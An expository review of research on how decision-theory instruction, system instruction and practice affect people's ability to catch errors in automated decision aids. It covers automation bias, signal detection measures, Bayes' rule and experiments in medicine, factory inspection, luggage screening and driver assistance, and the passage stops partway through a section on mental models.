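# How training affects people's ability to oversee automated decision aids

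## What overseeing a decision aid involves and how it is measured

A decision aid is a system that raises alerts, gives diagnoses or recommends actions, while a person, the operator, makes the final decision. Air traffic controllers use aids that warn of possible conflicts between aircraft, doctors use software that checks their prescriptions, and radiologists use AI tools that mark suspect regions on a head scan. These aids are usually right, and the operator is supposed to notice when they are wrong. An employer can prepare operators by teaching them decision theory, teaching them how the aid works, or letting them learn from using it. The choice may affect how well operators understand the aid, how many of its errors they catch, and how often they game it by supplying or altering inputs to get the answer they already wanted.

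Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using it, in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The goals of oversight vary in ambition. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Synergy is harder, because the person has to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so training for it matters well beyond the cockpits and control rooms where researchers first studied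 it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Training acts mainly on knowledge. Faas and colleagues also gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An operator who cannot redo all of the aid's work has to judge which outputs to check.

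### The errors an operator can make

A doctor on night duty on a hospital ward might use an aid that reads her patients' vital signs and laboratory results. When a patient is getting worse, the aid raises an alert, gives a diagnosis, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and recommends a treatment, such as antibiotics. The doctor can accept or reject any of this.

Suppose a patient is bleeding internally after surgery. If the aid gives no alert and the doctor therefore misses the bleeding, she has made an omission error. If the aid instead wrongly diagnoses sepsis and she orders antibiotics, she has made a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. She would have had to examine a patient the aid had not flagged to avoid the omission error, and question the diagnosis on her screen to avoid the commission error.

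The habit behind such errors is usually called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On the ward, for example, the doctor reads "sepsis" and does not open the blood results that would have pointed to bleeding.

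According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's disposition to complacency, most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than he or she should, and performs worse as a result. For example, after weeks of dependable alerts, our doctor stops checking on patients for whom the aid has raised no alert, and finds a patient's bleeding an hour late. It can be hard to judge how often the doctor should have checked. If the aid misses one emergency in ten thousand, infrequent checks may be a sensible use of her limited time, even though she will occasionally miss something. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless somebody has also recorded how often the operator checked and worked out how often was enough.

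The two terms overlap. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, which would pair them neatly with commission and omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), draws the line less sharply. It attributes both kinds of error to automation bias, and both phenomena largely to attention, with complacency appearing when other tasks compete for it. (The review also holds that training cannot prevent automation bias, a claim that experiments with planned failures can check.)

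In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with correct software support, incorrect support, or none. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give alerts, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no software. An unaided group is worth including in other studies because doctors also miss errors without an aid, and researchers need that comparison to tell how many misses the aid causes. Omission errors were 13.5% more frequent than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions.

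*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on commission errors in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility; of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, but wrong suggestions evidently misled even very experienced readers.

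Over-reliance and under-reliance are broader terms. The doctor over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects right advice, for example by dismissing a correct sepsis alert because the last three were false. Older work on automation often calls these "misuse" and "disuse", as does *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Both are behaviours, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace counting decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

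Some experiments use a narrower definition, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, counts in this way. It reports over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were initially correct, and under-reliance in 3.9% of the cases where the AI could have helped. Neither figure is comparable to a rate for all wrong advice accepted. For example, the narrower definition would not count the error of a night doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis she saw before forming her own view, because she had no first answer to give up.

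### Three kinds of training

Decision-theory instruction teaches operators, before they use the aid, how to weigh probabilities, evidence and the consequences of errors. The doctor would learn what share of alerts to expect to be false, how to combine an alert with what she sees at the bedside, and how the harm of a missed sepsis compares with that of a needless course of antibiotics. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states that a person should be more ready to conclude that there is a problem after an alert, and more ready to conclude that there is none without one. Because this instruction is not specific to one aid, it might carry over to the next system the hospital buys, which researchers call transfer, but it does not help the doctor tell which alerts are false.

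System instruction also comes before use, and teaches people the aid's rules, mechanism or known limits. Our doctor might learn that the aid takes in laboratory results only every six hours, or that it often mistakes a harmless fever after surgery for an infection. This is meant to give her a better mental model, a working idea of how the aid behaves, so that she can predict its outputs and know which ones to double-check. Instruction cannot cover limits that nobody has found yet, and knowing the rules might also make the aid easier to game.

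Learning by use means that the doctor learns about the aid by working with it. What she learns depends largely on whether she gets feedback. If she rejects an alert and the patient moves to another ward, she may never hear whether she was right. It also depends on which cases she happens to see. A trainee who practises for a week with an aid that makes no mistakes sees only evidence that it is reliable, much as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw ten good suggestions before the first bad one. Trainers can therefore deliberately include errors in the practice, which is called failure exposure.

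Researchers sometimes use "pre-training" to mean teaching people before they use a decision aid. This is unrelated to the pre-training of an AI model, which is the first stage of building it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

All three kinds of training might make an operator reject more wrong outputs, but this can happen in two different ways. Signal detection theory, a theory of decisions on uncertain evidence, distinguishes them. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the theory as a framework for human oversight.

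Some of the aid's outputs look more suspicious to the doctor than others. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look plausible, and some right ones look odd. She rejects any output that looks more suspicious than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity (d') is how much more suspicious wrong outputs look to her than right ones, on average. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, or how much evidence of error she needs before she rejects an output. Knowing the aid better can increase sensitivity, while a reminder to be careful may only move the cut-off.

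Two observable shares are enough for an estimate of d'. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects and F the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The formula assumes that suspiciousness follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and right outputs. An operator who rejects at random has H equal to F and a d' of zero, however many errors she stops.

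Suppose the aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong, to each of three hypothetical operators. The first has had no training, the second has just heard a warning that the aid makes mistakes, and the third has had training that helps her tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

| Operator | H | F | d' | Wrong outputs accepted (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
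| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 50 | 90 |
| After a warning | 0.70 | 0.225 | 1.28 | 30 | 202.5 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 30 | 90 |

(The half output is an average over many such runs.)

The warning makes the operator more suspicious of every output but leaves d' unchanged. She accepts 30 wrong outputs instead of 50, which looks like a success on its own, but she also rejects 112.5 more correct ones, between five and six for each extra error she catches. Only about a quarter of the outputs she rejects are wrong. The operator with better discrimination catches the same 20 extra errors without rejecting any more correct outputs.

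A study that reports only how much wrong advice people accepted would give both operators the same score, 30 out of 100. No statistical analysis of that score could separate them, because they differ only in what they did with the right outputs. A study that tests people only on wrong outputs has the same problem by design. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this criticism of research on vigilance, the ability to stay watchful over long periods. A detection rate can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion changes, and the common tasks produce too few false alarms to tell which.

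Measures of how often people follow advice have a different flaw, which is that they can miss improvements in how well people tell good advice from bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several such measures, including the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. In the example, the untrained operator accepts 860 recommendations and the operator with better discrimination accepts 840. The rate of agreement with the aid would therefore barely change, even though training had cut the number of accepted errors by two-fifths.

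Percent correct can also mislead. The three operators handle 86%, 77% and 88% of the recommendations correctly, while somebody who accepted everything without looking would score 90%. Whether that person is a good overseer depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection, which is a question for decision theory. The same arithmetic explains a finding in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) that when the AI is more accurate than the person, a general readiness to accept its advice can raise joint accuracy even if the person is poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

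An overseer can catch nearly every error and still reject most correct recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models check another model's recommendations, and varied how much detail the other model gave about its own checking. The checkers rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible checker wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The experiment had no human participants, so it is not evidence about people.

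Many papers give the criterion as c, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. The signs should be checked before comparing papers, because a negative c means readiness to reject in Chen and colleagues, who treat rejection as the positive response, but readiness to accept in *Beyond AI advice*. The value of c can also fall without the operator becoming more suspicious. By the convention of Chen and colleagues, it is about 0.64 for the untrained operator, 0.12 after the warning and 0.38 after the better training. After the better training, she still rejects a tenth of right outputs, so her cut-off has not moved relative to them. Her c is lower because the wrong outputs now stand out more, which moves the midpoint.

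These measures have two limits. First, H measures whether people reject wrong outputs, but not whether they then find the right answer. The doctor who rejects the diagnosis of sepsis still has to find the bleeding. Second, H and F cover omission errors only if researchers treat the absence of an alert as an output that can be wrong. They can then count how many emergencies the doctor finds that the aid missed, but to calculate F they must also count her needless checks on patients who were fine, which few people would think to record.

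### What a fair comparison of training methods needs

A hospital deciding which kind of training to buy should give each group of doctors in its comparison the same amount of training time. If one group practices with the aid for an afternoon and another hears a ten-minute talk about it, the hospital can't tell whether the first group did better because of the practice or the extra time. The untrained comparison group needs a briefing of similar length on something neutral, because even a little information can have an effect. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted from documents. What participants read before they started changed how well they detected errors.

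Researchers have to assign training at random, because doctors who sign up for a course in decision theory probably like numbers more than their colleagues do and might have caught more errors even without the course.

The test must contain errors that the trainees have not seen. A doctor who saw three bleeding patients falsely diagnosed with sepsis during failure exposure will recognise a fourth, which shows only that she remembers the first three. System instruction has the same problem if the lecturer named the limit being tested. The best test would include some errors of a kind that no group has seen or heard of, along with many correct outputs, so that both H and F can be measured.

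A test of the training has to take place well after the training itself. Operators are likely to be most suspicious of an aid in the minutes after a warning, but their job is to notice an error after weeks of good advice. A test on the day of the training can therefore make a method look effective even if its effect would be gone by the end of the month. The participants should also resemble the people who will do the work, but in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices.

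These demands conflict because good aids are seldom wrong, so a realistic test contains too few errors for good estimates. If the aid errs once in a hundred outputs, a doctor has to review about 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors. Experimenters can raise the error rate, as Dratsch and colleagues did with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, but participants may notice and become warier than they would be at work. Experimenters can instead stage a single failure after a long run of correct outputs. This is more realistic, but each participant then catches or misses only one error, which is too little data to calculate an individual d'. Researchers can still compare the share of each group that caught the failure, provided that they also report how much correct advice each group rejected.

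## Teaching decision theory before use

A course in decision theory would teach the doctor to calculate how likely an alert is to be right, when to reject advice, and when a check is worth her time. The calculations are short, but finding the numbers to put into them is harder.

### How likely an alert is to be right

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients on a hospital ward have sepsis, and that the aid raises an alert for 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. For every 1,000 patients, it raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its alerts are correct. This figure is low because the base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis, is only 2%. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so false alerts outnumber correct ones even though only 10% of patients without sepsis trigger an alert.

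Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of numbers. If b is the base rate, s the share of real cases that set off an alert and f the share of other patients who set one off, then

chance that an alert is right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In an intensive care unit where 200 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same aid would raise 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alerts would be correct. A doctor who moves from the ward to the unit should therefore take the same alert much more seriously, even though the aid has not changed.

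She can use the same rule to incorporate what she sees at the bedside. On the ward, the odds that an alert is right are 18 to 98. If she notices a sign that is five times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it, the odds become 90 to 98, or a 48% chance that the alert is right. This works only if the sign is new information. If she adjusts the odds for a fever that the aid has already taken into account, she counts the same evidence twice.

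Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, use "diagnostic values" for a system's s and f, and "predictive values" for the chances that an alert, or the absence of one, is correct. Descriptions of alerting systems usually give the diagnostic values, because these stay the same wherever a system is installed, but operators need the predictive values to make their decisions. Botzer and colleagues also cite several studies in which people worked out predictive values better from counts of cases than from probabilities, so a teacher would do well to start with counts, such as "18 out of 116 alerts", and introduce the formula later.

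### When to reject advice

Let p be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, C1 the cost of rejecting right advice and C2 the cost of accepting wrong advice. If the doctor accepts, her expected cost is p × C2. If she rejects, it is (1 − p) × C1. Rejecting is cheaper when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

On the ward, 98 of 116 alerts are false, so p, the chance that an alert is wrong, is about 0.84. If a missed sepsis is 20 times as harmful as a needless course of antibiotics, the cut-off is 20/21, or about 0.95, and the doctor should act on the alert even though it is probably wrong. Now suppose the aid recommends sending a patient home, and a wrong discharge is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary night in hospital. The cut-off is then 1/21, so she should reject the advice if it has more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. The same doctor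 may therefore be right to accept one recommendation that is probably wrong and reject another that is probably right. A general reminder to be careful would not help her with either decision.

This form of the rule assigns a value of zero to correct decisions. Botzer and colleagues give a fuller version with a value for each of the four possible outcomes, in which C1 and C2 become the differences in value between wrong and right decisions. Treated sepsis is still harmful, for example, so C1 is only the extra harm of leaving it untreated. In signal detection terms, an operator can use the rule to set her criterion, but it doesn't improve her sensitivity.

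### When to check

The doctor can also look further before she decides. Let q be the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, L the loss she avoids by catching it, and k the cost of the check. On average, the check pays for itself when

p × q × L > k

Suppose checking an output catches 80% of errors, each error caught saves 5,000 dollars, and the check takes 20 dollars' worth of an operator's time. If the aid is wrong in 2% of similar cases, the expected gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 80 dollars, so she should check. At an error rate of 0.2%, the expected gain is 8 dollars, so she should not. The break-even error rate is 20 / (0.8 × 5,000), or one error in 200 outputs.

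With these costs, routinely checking ward patients who have no alert would not be worthwhile, because only 2 of those 884 patients have sepsis. Checking would be worthwhile in intensive care, where 20 of the 740 patients without an alert have it. A calculation like this can determine whether an operator who seldom checks is complacent.

The simple form ignores the possibility that a check misleads. Suppose that in 5% of cases where the aid is right, the check makes the doctor think the aid is wrong, and that each needless rejection costs 2,000 dollars. At p = 0.02, this adds an expected cost of 0.98 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 98 dollars, so a check with an expected gain of 80 dollars is no longer worth making. The formula also holds only if she would have accepted the advice without the check and can correct any error she finds. Finally, k isn't fixed, because ten minutes of her time are worth more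 when three other patients are waiting.

It also leaves out what a check teaches her about the aid. If she stops checking because p was 0.002 last year, she won't find out if a software update has raised it to 0.02. Occasional random checks can therefore be worthwhile even when each one costs more than it is expected to save.

People check more in some of the cases where they should. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer varied how risky a situation seemed and whether an alarm system tended towards false alarms or misses, and recorded how often people looked for more information. In the high-risk condition, systems prone to false alarms led to more re-checking after both alarms and non-alarms. Checking more makes sense when the risk is high, because L is larger. However, a system prone to false alarms should seldom miss a problem, so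 people have the least need to check when it gives no alarm.

### The argument for the course, and whether abstract rules carry over

The argument for teaching operators decision theory is that they accept wrong advice and reject right advice because they weigh probabilities and costs badly. If they learn to weigh them correctly, they will make fewer costly errors, both with this aid and with later ones. For this to work, operators have to know p and the costs, and be able to apply the rules when they are short of time. Their errors must also come from poor weighing, not from failing to look at the evidence. Finally, they have to remember at the bedside the rules they learned in a classroom.

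There is good evidence that people can apply abstract rules to new problems. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample is likely to represent the whole population better. Their first experiment had 347 participants, adults and high school students from New Jersey. Some read a four-page explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and a further group did both in about 25 minutes. Everyone then answered 18 questions about everyday situations. The law of large numbers applied to 15 of them, such as whether a traveller who has played two slot machines for a few minutes should disbelieve an old man who has played them for years. The table gives the results for those 15.

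| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition with a brief example | 44% | 58% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and worked examples | 64% | 71% |

The one-sentence reminder made no reliable difference, so the longer lessons did more than remind people of the rule. All the worked examples were about things people can measure objectively, such as sports results and car repairs, but participants improved just as much on questions about lotteries and choosing a college. A second experiment with 166 undergraduates varied the subject of the examples and again found no special advantage for questions on the subject people had studied.

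The lesson had a small drawback. On seven of the 18 questions, participants could wrongly object that a sample was too small, which is the statistical equivalent of rejecting good advice. On three of these, about 16% of trained participants made the mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained ones. On the other four, the training did not seem to cause such mistakes.

Participants in both experiments took the test straight after the lesson, so Fong and colleagues also ran an experiment that tested students without reminding them of any training. They telephoned 193 male students who were taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were conducting a survey of opinions on sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that he probably won because he had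 an exceptionally good year. Of the students called in the first week, 16% gave this kind of answer, compared with 37% of those called in the last. The share rose from 50% to 70% on a question about early-season batting averages, but the course had no effect on answers to two other questions. The last-week students had also spent a term in their other classes, which may account for some of the gain.

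People seem to have more trouble noticing that a statistical rule applies than using it. Across all groups in the first experiment, participants reasoned statistically on 75% of the questions in which chance was obvious, but on only 33% of those about subjective judgments. When they did reason statistically, the quality of their answers differed little between the types of question. In another experiment, Fong and colleagues asked why a traveller is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where she had an excellent first meal. Only 5% of students with no training in statistics mentioned chance. In a version where the traveller chose his meals by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. The role of chance in a sepsis alert is not obvious either, so a course for operators should probably spend much of its time teaching them to recognise when a statistical rule applies.

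The results are also less informative about Bayes' rule than about sample size. Fong and colleagues warn that the effects of a short lesson may be limited to problems that some untrained people already answer statistically, and they deliberately left out harder ones. None of their participants had to combine a base rate with an alert or weigh the downsides of a decision.

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in medicine and psychology had large effects on reasoning. This supports the idea that people can learn general rules of reasoning, but it also means that a doctor may already know much of what a short course would teach her before she uses a decision aid.

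### Whether operators know the probabilities and the costs

An operator can seldom learn p from her own experience with a good aid. Suppose our doctor has followed up 100 of its outputs and found every one correct. An aid that is wrong 2% of the time would get all 100 right about 13% of the time, and an aid that is wrong 0.2% of the time would do so about 82% of the time. She has some evidence that hers is the better aid, but not enough to rule out the worse one. The difference matters because, with the costs above, she should check every output of the worse aid and none from the better one. A lesson on the law of large numbers might at least stop her from treating 100 cases as proof. For a usable estimate of p, she needs results from somebody who has tested the aid on thousands of cases like hers.

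The harms are also hard to compare. A doctor on the ward should act on an alert if missing a case of sepsis is more than about 5.4 times as harmful as giving a needless course of antibiotics, and ignore it otherwise. Two sensible doctors could easily disagree about whether the ratio is 4 or 20, and they would then treat identical patients differently even though both had applied the rule correctly.

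Botzer and colleagues avoided this difficulty by telling every participant the probabilities and the penalties, and still found that people used them poorly. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students inspected products in a simulated factory. A red signal meant that a product was probably faulty and a green one that it was probably intact, and the students had no other information about the product. They chose the threshold at which the signal turned red, and could change it after every ten products. Either 15% or 85% of the products in a batch were faulty. In some batches students lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these penalties were reversed. A third of the students also saw the predictive values for each threshold they considered, a third saw the diagnostic values, and the rest saw neither.

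The students moved the threshold in the right direction when either the fault rate or the costs changed. With predictive values on the screen, they adjusted to the fault rate almost as much as they should have. But they hardly responded to the costs. On the logarithmic scale that Botzer and colleagues used, the best threshold moved by about 1.75 when the costs were reversed, while the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. Neither the extra information nor practice changed this, even though the students saw the result of every decision immediately.

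Students who saw predictive values lost an average of 8.67 points per product, compared with 9.87 for those who saw diagnostic values and 11.75 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between the best and worst groups was statistically significant. In a second experiment with 57 students, the groups ranked in the same order, with losses of 7.48, 9.5 and 12.76 points. Many of these students said they had looked for a threshold at which they could be about 95% sure of one kind of result and about 85% sure of the other. This method works fairly well when the fault rate matters most, but it takes little account of costs. When the best threshold depended heavily on costs, students who saw predictive values did worse than the others.

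Botzer and colleagues tested displays, not training, but all their participants had taken statistics courses. These courses evidently had not taught them to give costs enough weight. A course in decision theory would presumably spend more time on costs and might do better. Still, people who knew the relevant numbers and had unlimited time fell well short of the rule, which suggests that operators on a busy ward may not follow it either.

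Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that giving users control of a threshold helps only if they have the relevant information and can adjust it correctly. Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers calculate the threshold and have the system set it automatically wherever possible. The person who most needs the course may then be whoever configures the aid for the hospital. This person has time to do the calculation properly, can get the error rates from the manufacturer or a trial, and can decide once for all the doctors how much each kind of error matters.

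### Time pressure, and errors from failing to look

The students in the factory experiments had no time limit for choosing a threshold, and took between 10 and 17 seconds on average. *Effects of Sensitivity, Criterion Shifts, and Subjective Confidence*, by Madhavan and Gonzalez, reports an experiment with time pressure but no decision aid. Over two days, 24 students looked for weapons in 800 X-ray images of luggage, with feedback after each image. For half of the students, each bag took four seconds to enter the screen, stopped for four seconds and took four seconds to leave, while for the other half each of these stages lasted two seconds.

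Students with less time were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Time pressure had no significant effect on their criterion, which is how much evidence they needed before they stopped a bag, but with 12 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Most students needed too much evidence, whether or not they were rushed. Because 40% of bags contained a weapon, the best criterion was 1.5 on the scale that Madhavan and Gonzalez used. This assumes that a missed weapon and a needless stop are equally bad, but no airport would treat them that way. When students had to remember four possible weapons instead of one, their average criteria for cluttered bags were between 3.2 and 4.7.

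So some errors do come from poor weighing, and a lesson on the rejection rule could in principle reduce them. But the harm that time pressure did was of a different kind, because people who had less time to look saw less. Knowing the correct cut-off would not have given them that time back. The students' settings were also closer to the best value on the second day, when they had more practice, so a course is not the only way to improve an operator's criterion. (The students in the factory had practice and feedback too and did not learn to weigh costs, but the luggage task did not require them to.)

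The distinction between weighing and looking matters even more for automation bias. Suppose the doctor never opens the blood results. Every sepsis alert on the ward then has the same chance of being wrong, about 84%, so the rejection rule leads her to the same decision each time. With a cost ratio of 20, she should accept every alert, including the one for the patient who is bleeding internally. She would apply the rule perfectly and catch no errors. Similarly, in the factory experiments, the signal was the only information students had about each product, so the best policy was always to follow it. They did so 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the experiment and the display, and each departure was on average a mistake.

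A doctor needs evidence about the patient to catch a wrong diagnosis, and the relevant part of the course is the lesson on the value of checking. That lesson can help if she skips the blood results because she underestimates what a check is worth. If she skips them because she is tired or attending to another patient, she has made no calculation for the course to correct. If automation bias is largely a matter of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey hold, the course addresses the smaller part of the problem.

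### Comparisons with other training and with practice

None of these studies directly compares a course in decision theory with practice on a decision aid. A few older experiments compare kinds of training for decision support systems, which are programs that help managers analyse a problem and choose between options.

In a laboratory experiment for a dissertation, 42 MBA students used a decision aid to put a set of jobs in order. Some had learned only how to operate its features and had to work out their own strategy. The others, who had learned the features as part of a suggested decision strategy, performed better. Among students who had learned only the features, those who scored high on a test of cognitive restructuring, the ability to select and reorganise information, did better than those who scored low. Among students who had learned the strategy, the low scorers did better.

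This is encouraging for instruction that covers more than which button to press. But a strategy for sequencing jobs is much more specific than Bayes' rule, and might be useless with another system. The experiment also measured performance only with a working system, so it doesn't show whether students would have noticed a bad recommendation.

Green and Hughes (1986), in *Effects of Decision Support Systems Training and Cognitive Style*, tested 63 managers before and after training with a decision support system generator, a tool for building such systems. How the type of training affected managers' first use of the tool depended on their cognitive style, or habitual way of handling information. If this is also true of decision aids, an average result could hide that a course helps some operators much more than others. However, initial use is very different from oversight, and the result does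 not show that either kind of training would help managers catch errors.

The closest evidence on whether to teach analysis or let people practise comes from research on dynamic decision making, in which each decision changes the situation the person faces next. According to one theory in this field, short and medium-length programmes should give people a very large amount of practice rather than try to teach them analysis. An experiment that randomly assigned 25 professionals to one approach or the other had results consistent with the theory, but with so few people, only a large difference could have contradicted it. The theory was also meant to explain why people learn so poorly in these tasks. Neither repeated trials nor more elaborate analytic training had helped much, so a trainer cannot assume that ordinary amounts of practice would work better than a lecture.

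## Understanding how the aid works: instruction compared with use

A doctor who has learned decision theory still has to judge which of the aid's alerts are doubtful. For that she needs to know something about the aid itself, which she can learn from a lesson or from months of using it. Several experiments compare these sources of understanding, though mostly with machines that people operate and partly self-driving cars. Researchers mean different things by "understanding", which may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

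### Four kinds of understanding and how to test them

An operator can know the procedure for using an aid, the rules that link its inputs to its outputs, the mechanism behind those rules, or the limits beyond which it fails.

| What the doctor knows | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | How to open the results behind an alert, and whom to call | She carries out the steps, or recalls them after a delay |
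| Rules | A fever together with a fast pulse sets off a sepsis alert | She predicts what the aid will do with a new patient |
| Mechanism | The aid takes in laboratory results only every six hours | She explains an odd output or finds the cause of a fault |
| Limits | The aid often mistakes a harmless fever after surgery for an infection | She picks out the cases that the aid will get wrong |

She can have one kind of knowledge without the others. She may handle every alert exactly as the hospital requires without knowing why the aid raised it. Or she may know that laboratory results arrive every six hours without realising that the aid could miss a patient who starts bleeding just after a blood test. She would then answer a recall question about the six hours correctly, but would go wrong if asked to predict the aid's output for the bleeding patient.

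*Tell Me More* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) makes a coarser distinction between functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which cover how and why it works.

Asking operators how well they understand the aid is the easiest test of their understanding, but also the weakest. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 37 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, a type of advanced driver assistance system (ADAS). It keeps the car at a set speed and slows it behind slower traffic, but it can't handle every situation. Because it acts by itself instead of giving advice, the closest a driver can come to rejecting a recommendation is to take over from it.

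Six times in six months, the drivers judged 20 statements about such systems true or false, for example that the system reacts to a construction cone in the road. They rated their confidence in each answer, and also described how the car would behave in three scenarios. Their average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Their confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1% of the maximum, which chance could hardly explain. (The lowest possible confidence rating counted as 25%, so only the trends are comparable, not the levels.)

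Carney and colleagues then sorted the drivers into four groups by their final score and confidence.

| Group after six months | Drivers | Final score | Change in score (points) | Final confidence | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high confidence | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| High score, lower confidence | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Low score, high confidence | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
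| Low score, lower confidence | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The 12 drivers in the third row gained almost as much confidence as the best group but learned nothing measurable. An employer who relied on self-ratings would have ranked them above the eight drivers in the second row, who scored 20 points higher. Sorting drivers by their last test exaggerates how much the high-scoring groups learned, because those groups include anyone who happened to do well that day. Even so, a third of the drivers ended up confident and often wrong. Mohammad (2026) cites surveys and studies of everyday driving in which many drivers similarly overlooked functions their cars had or overestimated what those functions could do.

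### When knowing the mechanism helps

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) take the view that knowing what goes on inside a device helps people only if they can work out from it what to do. They mention the telephone as a reason to doubt that people need this knowledge, since almost everybody can make a call and very few people know how the telephone system works.

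In their first experiment, 40 people learned ten procedures for making a light on a control panel flash, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned about a fictional mechanism in which the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship Enterprise. They studied a diagram of how energy flowed from the ship's power supply through a booster into two accumulators, and from either accumulator to the phasers. They had to pass a test on the mechanism before learning the procedures.

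| | Rote learning | Lesson on the mechanism first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures, after one week | 71% | 78% |
| Trials on which people found a shortcut | 2% | 10% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The lesson took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so the people who had it spent about six minutes longer in training. We can't tell from the experiment whether six more minutes of practice would have helped the others as much.

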